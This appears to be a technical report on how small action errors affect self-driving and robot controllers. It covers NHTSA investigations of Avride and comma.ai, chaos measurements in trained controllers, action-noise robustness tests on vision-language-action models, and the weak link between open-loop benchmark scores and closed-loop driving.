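Avride, a developer of self-driving software, operates test cars in Texas with an operator in the driver's seat. Some have carried paying passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 6 May 2026. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes with the system engaged and one alleged minor injury. Videos showed cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them or into the path of those vehicles. Cars also failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA suspects "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

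In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. The company acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that a car could veer, merge or change lanes without yielding or leaving an adequate margin. These maneuvers included abrupt steering in response to a developing conflict, sometimes with too little warning for the operator to intervene. Avride attributed the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in certain situations, which could mean a steering error, a wrong prediction of another car's movement or a bad decision to change lanes.

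The repairs suggest that the car's decisions were a large part of the problem. Three updates between January and March 2026 restricted the car's sideways manoeuvres and the lanes it could choose, and blocked lane changes when the software detected a potential conflict. None of them was meant to make the car steer more accurately along a chosen path. Avride considers the problem resolved as of 27 April, when the last of the three updates had reached every affected car. A fourth update, which warns the operator of a possible collision, had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August.

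Avride's report refers to 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, while NHTSA's document refers to 16 crashes. Avride's report does not match individual incidents to software versions. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, but the investigation includes failures to slow down and collisions with objects. Neither document shows that a small steering error grew, so none of these crashes counts as an example of a small action error causing an accident.

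### The investigation of comma.ai

comma.ai, whose first steering model drifted out of its lane, now faces an investigation into a different kind of failure. NHTSA opened it on 21 September 2026 after five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that two of the crashes killed three people and that four injured 11 others. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices that owners fit to their cars, along with the openpilot software. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the other vehicles.

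In one of the fatal collisions, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on. In its crash report, comma.ai said that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) identifies the software as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot, and reports that comma.ai had not yet answered a request for comment from the news site TechCrunch. On its website, the company warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can impair openpilot's speed control, and that openpilot is designed to limit how hard it brakes and accelerates.

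It is not yet clear what controlled the car in each of the five crashes. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of them, but it can be on without driving the car. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that on some cars openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's cruise control handles speed and braking. A failure to brake in such a car might not be openpilot's. The allegation concerns detection and response, and the investigation remains open, so these crashes don't count as examples of accidents caused by small action errors either.

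Two better-established cases show the same pattern. In fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, cars using Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance hit stopped vehicles. The NTSB found no record of the driver or the system braking or steering just before impact in either crash, so there was no last-moment action for a control loop to amplify.

Other cases involve a car's decisions, such as whether to stop for a school bus, which more accurate steering would not change. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars that drove through red lights or against traffic with the company's FSD system engaged. In November 2026, it opened a review of Waymo's recall for passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the software fix.

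### How common are such accidents?

Public crash data do not allow an estimate of how often small action errors cause accidents. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, but the reports describe only what a vehicle hit and in what circumstances. To identify a small action error as the cause, an investigator would also need the path the software intended, the commands it issued, the movements of the actuators and the vehicle's response, all on one time scale. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, by NHTSA researcher Espeland (2026), presents the reports as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

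Some crashes never enter the data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that a manufacturer has to report only crashes it has received notice of, so a company that collects less data may have less to report. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB complained that no federal rule requires cars to record data about partial automation, which leaves crash information inconsistent and often unavailable to investigators. When Lambert looked for the five comma.ai crash reports in NHTSA's public data, one was missing.

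Crash data also leave out most of the relevant events. If feedback corrects a small error or a driver takes over in time, there is no crash and usually no public report. Avride consulted its records of near misses and driver takeovers when it reassessed its software. Such records could show how often small errors start to grow, but the recall report does not include them.

A single accident is weak evidence of an accident rate, even when the distance driven is known. TuSimple counted one road incident for which it was responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing. If such incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one in about 1.3 million miles to one in about 285 million. The incident also began with a badly wrong command, so it can't be used to estimate how often small errors grow into accidents.

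## How are trained controllers tested for sensitivity, and what do the tests find?

Researchers disturb a trained controller slightly and compare the result with an undisturbed run. They can change a single action, measure how fast two almost identical runs separate, or add errors throughout a run and count how often the controller still succeeds. In simulations, controllers for walking and running robots were chaotic, so a difference too small to measure can change the rest of a run. For robot arms, test results differ on how much random error in the commands causes failure, but late commands did much more harm than lost ones.

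### The effect of one changed action

The most direct measure of sensitivity is a derivative, the change in the outcome per unit of change in one action. An engineer can estimate it by running a simulation twice from the same start, changing one action slightly in the second run, and dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in action.

Suppose a car with a 3-metre wheelbase steers one degree wrong for a hundredth of a second, and nothing corrects the error. According to the bicycle model without tyre slip, the car will be 9 millimetres off course after 1.85 seconds if it is travelling at 8.94 metres per second, and almost 10 centimetres off at 30 metres per second.

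In closed loop the policy reacts to the deviation, so the derivative has to include every later action. For small changes, each step multiplies the deviation by a table of numbers called a Jacobian:

G = A + B·P

A describes how the next state changes with the present state, B how it changes with the action, and P how the policy changes its action with the state. If an action error Δu occurs at step k, the deviation at step n is

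G(n−1)·G(n−2)·…·G(k+1)·B(k)·Δu

Multiplying this by how strongly the outcome depends on the state gives the effect on the outcome. In the one-line model, every G is the factor a.

When the state has several numbers, the order of the Jacobians also matters. Suppose one Jacobian turns a deviation (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x). Applying either one twice in a row erases any deviation, but alternating them can quadruple a deviation in x every two steps. A controller that is stable in each of two situations can therefore be unstable when it keeps switching between them.

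It is easier to calculate a ceiling than the exact product. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, derive one for the return, which is the total reward a controller collects. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If no step can stretch a deviation by more than a factor K, then over T steps the return changes by at most

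R·((γK)ᵀ − 1)/(γK − 1)

per unit of change in the starting state, where R is the same sensitivity for a single reward. With K = 1.1, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, this is about 57,000·R. The true value can be far lower, because the ceiling assumes that every step stretches the deviation as much as any step can.

### The Lyapunov exponent

The product of Jacobians depends on where a run starts and how long it lasts. The Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate over a very long run:

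λ = (1/t)·ln(distance after t steps / distance at the start)

for a starting distance close to zero and a large t. In the one-line model λ is ln a, or −0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.095 for a = 1.1. The growth rate p of an unstable aircraft or car is also a Lyapunov exponent, but per second. At 1.15 per second, the oversteering car has an exponent of 0.0115 per step of a hundredth of a second, so exponents are comparable only if they use the same unit of time.

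A system has as many exponents as there are numbers in its state. If the largest is negative, nearby runs converge and the system is stable. If the largest is positive, nearby runs separate, and the system is unstable or chaotic depending on the sum of all the exponents. When the sum is positive, a small cloud of starting states grows in volume and the system is unstable. When the sum is negative, the system is chaotic. The cloud stretches in some directions but shrinks in volume overall, and nearby runs separate exponentially while staying within a limited region.

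An exponent describes only very small deviations, so it can miss brittleness. The invented car that becomes unstable beyond a deviation of 0.05 looks very stable by this measure, with an exponent of −0.69 near its intended path.

### Chaos in simulated walkers

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured the full set of exponents for trained neural-network controllers, to their knowledge for the first time. They used seven simulated tasks, including moving a point to a target and making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained three controllers with each of three reinforcement learning methods (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3), in which a controller learns from reward by trial and error. The simulations contained no randomness.

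To measure the exponents, the researchers shifted the starting state by 0.0001 in each direction and followed the shifted copies for 1,000 steps. They did this for 20 starting states. Every ten steps they scaled the separations back down, because otherwise the copies would soon have been as far apart as they could get and the measured growth would have stopped. Without the rescaling, a walker with a true exponent of 0.16 would have appeared to have one of about 0.009.

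They shifted states rather than actions, but a wrong action shifts the state one step later, and that shift then grows in the same way.

In the four standing, walking and running tasks, all three methods produced chaotic controllers. In one example, Young and Pugeault tilted a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction at the start. The runs stayed together for about 50 steps and then diverged, and their total rewards differed significantly.

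In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small deviations died out. These tasks reward a controller for holding the system in one place, which is more like lane keeping than walking is, although the study did not include a car. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in these tasks. The table gives Dreamer V3's average scores and largest exponents, and two figures derived from the exponents.

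| Task | Score out of 1,000 | Exponent per step | Steps to double a deviation | Steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 21 | 283 |
| Balancing a pole | 979 | 0.025 | 28 | 370 |
| Swinging up a pole | 781 | 0.015 | 47 | 618 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 0.169 | 4.1 | 55 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 0.161 | 4.3 | 57 |
| Walker, running | 646 | 0.135 | 5.2 | 68 |
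| Cheetah, running | 738 | 0.034 | 21 | 273 |

With a controller that took no actions, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so the trained controllers created the chaos. But this is a weak comparison for a walker, which presumably falls over and lies still if it does nothing.

### How far ahead a run is predictable

The last column of the table is a prediction horizon. If someone knows the starting state to within δ, and a prediction becomes useless once it is wrong by D, it remains useful for about

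ln(D/δ)/λ steps

For the walking robot, with δ = 0.0001 and D = 1, the horizon is 57 steps. Knowing the starting state ten thousand times more accurately only doubles the horizon to 114 steps, because each tenfold improvement adds about 14 steps. Rudd-Jones and colleagues use the simpler figure 1/λ, the time in which a deviation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 6 steps for the walking robot.

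These horizons apply to single runs. The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can still be predictable, as Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate with the logistic map, a formula that turns each number into the next. In the version x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), small differences double at every step on average, so nobody can predict x after a hundred steps. Yet from almost any starting point between 0 and 1, x spends a third of its time above 0.75. Similarly, an engineer may be able to estimate how often a chaotic controller fails, even if they can't predict which runs will fail.

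The mathematical result behind this requires that a small change in the state only slightly changes the probabilities of what comes next, and that discounting outweighs any remaining growth. Sensor noise and other randomness often help meet this requirement. A chaotic system without randomness doesn't meet it if the controller observes the full state.

### When a high average hides bad runs

Dreamer V3's standing walker scored 973 out of 1,000 on average, even though it was among the most chaotic systems in the study. Many different movements can earn a high score, and a score that depends on an upright torso may hardly change if the legs move differently. In the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's movements were chaotic but its rewards were not. The cart and pole kept moving unpredictably within a region where the reward was high.

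In the standing, walking and running tasks, the rewards themselves were chaotic. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a small initial disturbance to a SAC-controlled walker, most runs went well, but some earned far less. Average reward can hide these bad runs, which in a car might be crashes. A controller that scores 950 in nineteen runs out of twenty and zero in the other averages about 902, the same as one that scores 902 every time.

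The return can even become a fractal function of the starting state, with a graph that stays jagged however far one zooms in. Suppose two runs start a distance δ apart and behave differently once the distance reaches 1, which takes T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. If every step earns about the same reward, the share of the discounted return still to come at that point is

γᵀ = δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ

For the walking robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, α is 0.062. With an initial difference of δ = 0.0001, the runs diverge after 57 steps, when 56% of the discounted return is still to come. Making the initial difference ten thousand times smaller lowers this share only to 32%.

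If λ is below −ln γ, discounting reduces the weight of later rewards faster than the runs separate, and the return changes smoothly with the start. If λ is above −ln γ, the return is a fractal, by an earlier theorem that Young and Pugeault cite. For γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, and every exponent in the table exceeds it. Only an endless run produces a fractal. The return of a 1,000-step run can be smooth, but it can change so steeply that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

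### Adding errors on purpose

The third measurement is the success rate when a researcher adds errors of a realistic size during a run. It captures what derivatives and exponents leave out, such as collisions, unfamiliar camera images and actuators at their limits. For action errors, the test program changes each command after the policy chooses it and before the machine carries it out.

Testing with random errors shows how a controller handles typical disturbances, but it can easily miss a rare, dangerous sequence of errors. Even 200 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%.

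A worst-case action disturbance is the disturbance within a set size limit that lowers the success rate most. In the one-line model, this is a constant error when a is positive. With a = 0.98, a constant error eventually produces a deviation 50 times its own size, while independent random errors of the same typical size produce a typical deviation five times that size. In a system that swings back and forth, the worst disturbance reverses in time with the swing, like the rudder movements on flight 587.

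Researchers have to search for the worst-case error for a neural network. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RobustVLA* for π0, a vision-language-action model that generates actions by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards an action. It learns the direction of each step from demonstrated actions. Success or failure only becomes clear at the end of a run, so the researchers search for the error, within a set limit, that most increases the mismatch between the model's directions and those given by the demonstrations.

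They support this substitute with a correlation of −0.95 between the mismatch and the success rate. But they measured success under ordinary action errors, so the correlation does not show that the search finds the errors most likely to cause failure. They also used the search only for training. All their test disturbances were random or fixed, so none of their success rates measures worst-case performance.

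### Three tests that disagree

Guo and colleagues tested π0 on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They applied 17 kinds of disturbance. π0 succeeded in 96.0% of attempts without disturbance, but its average success rate fell to 44.5% with disturbed actions, 62.6% with disturbed camera images, 74.8% with changed surroundings and 80.9% with altered instructions. The team concluded that actions are the most fragile channel, although the lowest success rate for any single disturbance, 20.8%, came from dead pixels in the images.

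Guo and colleagues also increased the disturbance gradually. Commands in LIBERO run from −1 to 1. At a noise level of 0.05, or 2.5% of that range, π0's success rate fell to 52.4%, and at 0.1 (5%) π0 failed every time.

In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, action disturbances were among the less harmful. The study covered 93,800 runs with seven models, 22 kinds of disturbance and three levels of severity. On average, models kept 60.8% of their normal success when the researchers disturbed their actions, compared with 56.4% for disturbances to language, 55.4% for vision and 54.0% for the robot's sense of its own position. Only changes to the surroundings did less harm, leaving 73.8%.

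A second paper called *RobustVLA*, by a different team, reports a third test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve around zero, to the actions of several models on LIBERO. They also proved an upper limit on the reward lost to such noise, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can increase a deviation by 10%, the growth factor is about 190 million after 200 steps, so only tests can show how much noise a robot tolerates in practice.

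The table compares success rates in the three studies. The first row shows results for the gradual increase used by Guo and colleagues. The other rows are for Gaussian noise, with the level given as its standard deviation.

| Test and model | Noise 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, π0, gradual increase | 52.4% | 0% | | |
| Guo and colleagues, π0 | | | | 31.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, π0 | | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
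| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, π0.5 | 73.5% | 68.5% | | |
| Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 59.0% | 51.0% | | |

### What explains the difference?

Results differ widely between studies even for the same model, so the use of newer models cannot be the main explanation. On the same benchmark, at a noise level of 0.1, π0 failed every time in one study and succeeded 77.5% of the time in another. The older model OpenVLA succeeded in 53.6% of attempts at a noise level of 0.1 in Zhang and colleagues' test, but in only 25.4% in Guo and colleagues' test, where the random errors were no larger than 0.04.

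A mismatch in the noise scales is more likely. Guo and colleagues' result for Gaussian noise at 0.3 falls between Zhang and colleagues' results at 0.2 and 0.3, so the two teams roughly agree there. But Guo and colleagues' result conflicts with their own finding that π0 always fails at 0.1. Perhaps the two tests used different units. Many models output numbers on their own scale, which a program then converts into commands. If an output of 1 stands for a command of 0.3, noise of 0.1 added before the conversion becomes 0.03 afterwards.

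The damage also depends on the kind of error. In Guo and colleagues' test, a constant error of 0.03 in every part of the command reduced π0's success rate to 23.0%, whereas random errors of up to 0.04 reduced it only to 63.5%. Chen and colleagues tested random noise, delay and dropped commands, but not a constant error, which may be one reason their action disturbances did less damage.

Constant errors can also come from the policy. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that the random numbers a flow-matching model starts from can push its actions in a similar direction across different tasks, sometimes for a whole run. Correcting this bias raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 93.8% to 98.6%.

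Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of undisturbed runs but in only about 74% of runs with the mildest image compression, the mildest image noise or a 10% change in brightness. With the mildest action noise (standard deviation 0.01), it succeeded in 73.0%. These disturbances differ in kind and are mostly slight, so they are unlikely to have caused nearly the same loss independently. A problem that affected one of LIBERO's four equal groups of tasks in the disturbed runs could explain the loss, which is close to a quarter.

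If 74% is the more appropriate starting point, action noise of 0.1 lowered π0.5's score by only about six percentage points. A loss common to nearly all disturbed runs would also explain why OpenVLA-OFT scored so much lower at 0.1 in this study (51.0%) than in Zhang and colleagues' (87.4%), but not why π0 failed completely in Guo and colleagues' gradual test.

A ranking of channels is meaningful only if the disturbances are equally severe. Chen and colleagues set the severity separately for each kind of disturbance. Guo and colleagues used the same percentage of the maximum value in every channel, but this does not make the disturbances equally severe either. Random noise in an image spreads over thousands of pixels and partly averages out, whereas noise in a command directly changes the seven numbers that move the arm and gripper. In a car whose front wheels turn 30 degrees either way, 2.5%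 of the range is 1.5 degrees. A constant error of that size is almost twice the 0.84 degrees that the car in the lane-drift calculation can tolerate at 20 miles per hour.

The word "action" can also mean different things. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for "action perturbations", which are changes in object size and starting positions. The commands remain correct, so the results don't measure tolerance to action errors.

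Starting positions also matter because an action error does harm by moving the robot to a different position. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the arm's initial pose, and π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. A model this dependent on familiar positions could fail after any action error that moves the arm out of them.

### Late commands and lost commands

Delay was the most damaging of the three action disturbances in Chen and colleagues' test. Averaged over the three severity levels, the seven models kept 47.7% of their normal success with delayed commands, about 65% with noisy commands and 70.2% with dropped ones. Delayed commands did more harm than dropped ones in every model. With a delay of five steps, the models kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their normal success.

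π0.5 shows the contrast clearly. As the share of dropped commands rose from 5% to 20%, its success barely changed, from 73.5% to 72.5%. As the delay rose from one step to five, its success fell from 72.5% to 35.0%.

Stability margins probably explain this. The test program replaced each dropped command with zero. Each command tells the arm how far to move, so a zero keeps it still for one step. Losing one command in five therefore acts roughly like lowering the gain by 20%, which a well-designed loop easily tolerates. A delay adds phase lag and also makes the gripper close late, when the arm may already have moved.

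A delay of five steps is not necessarily as severe as losing 20% of commands at random. Losing many commands in a row, as in a communication failure, could do much more damage than losing the same number one at a time.

### A success can still be a bad run

A success rate does not distinguish runs that nearly failed from smooth ones. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compares only successful runs on LIBERO, with and without disturbances. In one example, π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate after the researchers had moved the camera. It dropped the bowl, picked it up again and completed the task. The benchmark records this as an ordinary success.

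Higham and colleagues therefore also measured how long each run took, how far the arm and gripper moved, and how abruptly the arm's acceleration changed. They found that two models sometimes succeeded about equally often under the same disturbance but moved very differently. For a car, a comparable measure would be the least lane budget it had left at any point in the drive, which would distinguish a car that stayed near the centre from one that almost left its lane.

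## Why can a driving model match recorded drives and still drive badly?

A score on recorded drives measures how closely a model agrees with a human driver in positions the human reached, not what the model does after its own errors have moved the car somewhere else. Models with the same score can therefore drive very differently, and some of the highest-scoring models drive off the road.

At each moment of a recorded drive, the model receives the camera images and predicts either a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds. A program compares this prediction with what the human driver did and averages the error over the recording. For paths, the usual measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and driven positions. The next image comes from the recording whatever the model predicts, so it always shows the view from where the human driver put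 the car.

### Equal errors, unequal drift

Suppose three models steer a car with a 3-metre wheelbase along a straight lane at 20 metres per second. Each model's steering is always off by exactly 0.2 degrees at the front wheels, but the error switches between left and right at a different interval for each model. The table shows how far the car drifts in two seconds, assuming no tyre slip and no correction.

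| Steering error | Average size | Mean squared error | Offset after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2° and −0.2°, switching every 0.1 s | 0.2° | 0.04 | 0.05 m |
| +0.2° and −0.2°, switching every second | 0.2° | 0.04 | 0.47 m |
| Always +0.2° | 0.2° | 0.04 | 0.93 m |

The constant error moves the car sideways by the full lane margin of 0.668 metres in 1.7 seconds. All three models get the same score on the recorded drives because averaging the size of the errors discards their direction and order.

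Adding up the signed errors over several seconds would distinguish these three. Codevilla, López and colleagues tried this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) and were surprised that it did not predict driving success any better. One likely reason is that drift also depends on how a model reacts to being off centre. If the model with the constant error steers back 1 degree for every metre of offset, and also corrects its heading, the car settles 20 centimetres from the centre, where the correction cancels the error. If the model ignores its position, the car leaves the lane. Both versions make the same predictions on a recording of someone who keeps to the centre.

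### Early evidence from CARLA

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator and tested each at several stages of training. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 trips it completed in a town it had never seen. Among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, lower mean squared error went with more completed trips with a correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the error doesn't predict success and 1 means it predicts success perfectly.

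Two of the networks had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips.

The correlation depended heavily on the choice of recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberately disturbed steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera captures roughly what the front camera would if the car had turned the wrong way, so the model's errors on those images help show how well it can recover.

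It also helped to count how often the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle. This measure identified the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons, while mean squared error identified it in 6. The count gives more weight to small errors on straight roads, where the correct angle is close to zero.

### When better scores went with worse driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative relationship between how closely planners match recorded drives and how well they drive in simulation. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It gives each planner an exact map and the exact positions of other road users, so poor vision cannot explain the results. The closed-loop scores below come from 15-second simulations in which the other traffic repeats its recorded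 movements.

| Planner | Recorded score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, then learned) | 84 | 93 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.89. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, has the lowest recorded score but drives better than every learned planner in the table. In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its recorded score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human driver's lane, but half a second into the simulation it was already extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually drove off the road.

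A planner can get much better at matching recorded drives without driving any better. PDM-Hybrid takes the first two seconds of its plan from PDM-Closed and adds learned corrections to the rest, up to eight seconds ahead. The corrections raise the score for matching recorded drives from 42 to 84, but the closed-loop score stays at 93 because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan to choose its actions.

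nuPlan can also simulate traffic that reacts, but it does so with a version of the IDM rule. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the benchmark, warns that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. It can't account for the result here, since IDM scores 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with reacting traffic.

### Simulating a few seconds of each plan

Newer benchmarks judge what would happen if the car followed a plan, instead of how closely the plan matches the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives a model real camera images and lets it plan four seconds ahead. A simple simulation then drives the car along this fixed plan while other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

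(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5·time to collision + 5·progress + 2·comfort)/12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. A safe lane change no longer loses points merely because the human driver stayed in lane.

The benchmark also leaves out scenes that are too easy. On the full data, a baseline that kept its speed and heading constant scored 79%, while the human drivers scored 91%. On the scenes that remained after filtering, the baseline scored 22% and the human drivers scored 95%.

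The model still plans only once per scene, from a position that a human driver reached. NAVSIM's second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses this by having the model also plan from other positions, using images created in advance. These positions surround the place the human driver reached four seconds later, up to two metres to either side. Results from the positions closest to the end of the model's first plan count most. The test therefore covers some recovery from errors without a full simulation, and it takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second closed-loop run.

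A camera-based model called LTF scored 62.3 on real images from the original positions, 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, and 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions. This suggests that the change in position lowered the score far more than the quality of the artificial images did.

### How well do the scores agree now?

Bench2Drive is a widely used closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where traffic reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) trained variants of a single model,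 TransFuser, and tested them on longer CARLA routes. The table leaves out minus signs.

| Study | Recorded score | Closed-loop score | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | One simulated plan | nuPlan | 83 | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | Plans from shifted positions added | nuPlan | 83 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | Path error | Bench2Drive | 7 | 0.36, not significant |
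| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.90 |
| Aich and colleagues | Best earlier measure | CARLA | 82 | 0.61 |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | CARLA | 82 | 0.69 |

Simulated plans clearly predict driving better than path error does. But the 0.90 rests on eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. (For path error, the seven published pairs give a rank correlation of about 0.14 by the usual formula, even weaker than the stated 0.36.)

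The range of models also affects these figures. Cao and colleagues included planners that simply hold their speed, and any reasonable score ranks these below a good planner. The TransFuser variants are more alike and harder to rank. NAVSIM's score predicted their driving less well than the uncertainty-weighted error did, which gives more weight to moments when the network's predictions vary as parts of it are randomly switched off. Aich and colleagues tuned how this measure combines several kinds of error, so its advantage may be smaller on new models.

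A measure that predicts driving performance well in one setting can predict it poorly in another. Codevilla and colleagues recommended a measure that checks only whether a model steers left, right or straight. Its correlation with success was 0.65 in their tests, but its correlation with the driving score in the newer tests was 0.22.

Even when scores on two benchmarks correlate strongly, using one of them to choose a model can lead to a serious mistake. SafeDrive ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for overcautious, slow driving, but this explanation is doubtful. They say the version of Bench2Drive they used measures slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress along the route on NAVSIM than VADv2, which ranked below it there but above it on Bench2Drive.

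### Models that plan turns but cannot drive them

Turns at junctions show the gap most clearly. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. On NAVSIM's turning scenes, the four models with a NAVSIM score planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four completed only 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Other traffic was rarely the problem, since only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault.

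The same model often passed a turn from one starting position and failed it from another, although the two drives looked alike until the car entered the junction. The researchers therefore disturbed cars at the entry of turns that the models normally passed. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. A rotation of 4 degrees caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for one model, 5 of 27 for another and 14 of 44 for a third. These failures occurred only when the car turned towards one side, which differed between models.

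About half the failed turns (36 of 71) succeeded when the plans were rotated to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. Only three succeeded when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. The failures therefore came largely from small heading errors that the models did not correct, even though the models could plan the turn from a human driver's position. One model's planned position two seconds ahead was outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from recorded positions, and in 12% when the model was driving.

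### Plans that change from frame to frame

Most end-to-end driving models produce a new path several times a second, and a separate controller turns each path into steering. If consecutive paths don't line up, the steering changes even though the road has not. Suppose the controller aims at a point on the path 20 metres ahead, and the next path passes 30 centimetres further left there. The steering angle then changes by 2·3·0.3/20² = 0.0045 radians, or 0.26 degrees, which is more than the error in the earlier example.

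If the path jumps back in the next frame, the car hardly moves sideways, but passengers feel the jolts and the steering motor may not keep up. If it jumps back only after a second, the car swings noticeably, and a controller with too much delay can amplify the swing.

Average displacement error misses these jumps because it scores each path separately and treats its points as unconnected positions. In *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Kim and Kong (2026) therefore measure steering jerk (how abruptly the steering command changes) and curvature variation (how much the bend of the planned path changes between frames). They compared a standard model with one trained on smoother examples on 100 CARLA routes of about 300 metres.

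| | Standard training | Smoother examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steering jerk | 19.11 | 16.13 |
| Curvature variation | 0.0430 | 0.0289 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 5.06 | 1.91 |
| Driving score | 58.7 | 75.1 |

The new training also changed how the model handled speed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from steadier steering.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. They left the driving models unchanged and added a program that keeps the last point of each planned path, connects its start smoothly to the car's recent motion, and smooths the points between. Before smoothing, 44% of the points planned by the model VaVAM in the HUGSIM simulator broke limits on turning or acceleration. Smoothing removed all these violations and raised the driving score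 from 23.1 to 39.6, although the average distance from the human path changed by only 3 centimetres. For the model UniAD, smoothing moved the paths 3 centimetres further from the human path, yet the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

Before smoothing, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed drives (2.0 metres).

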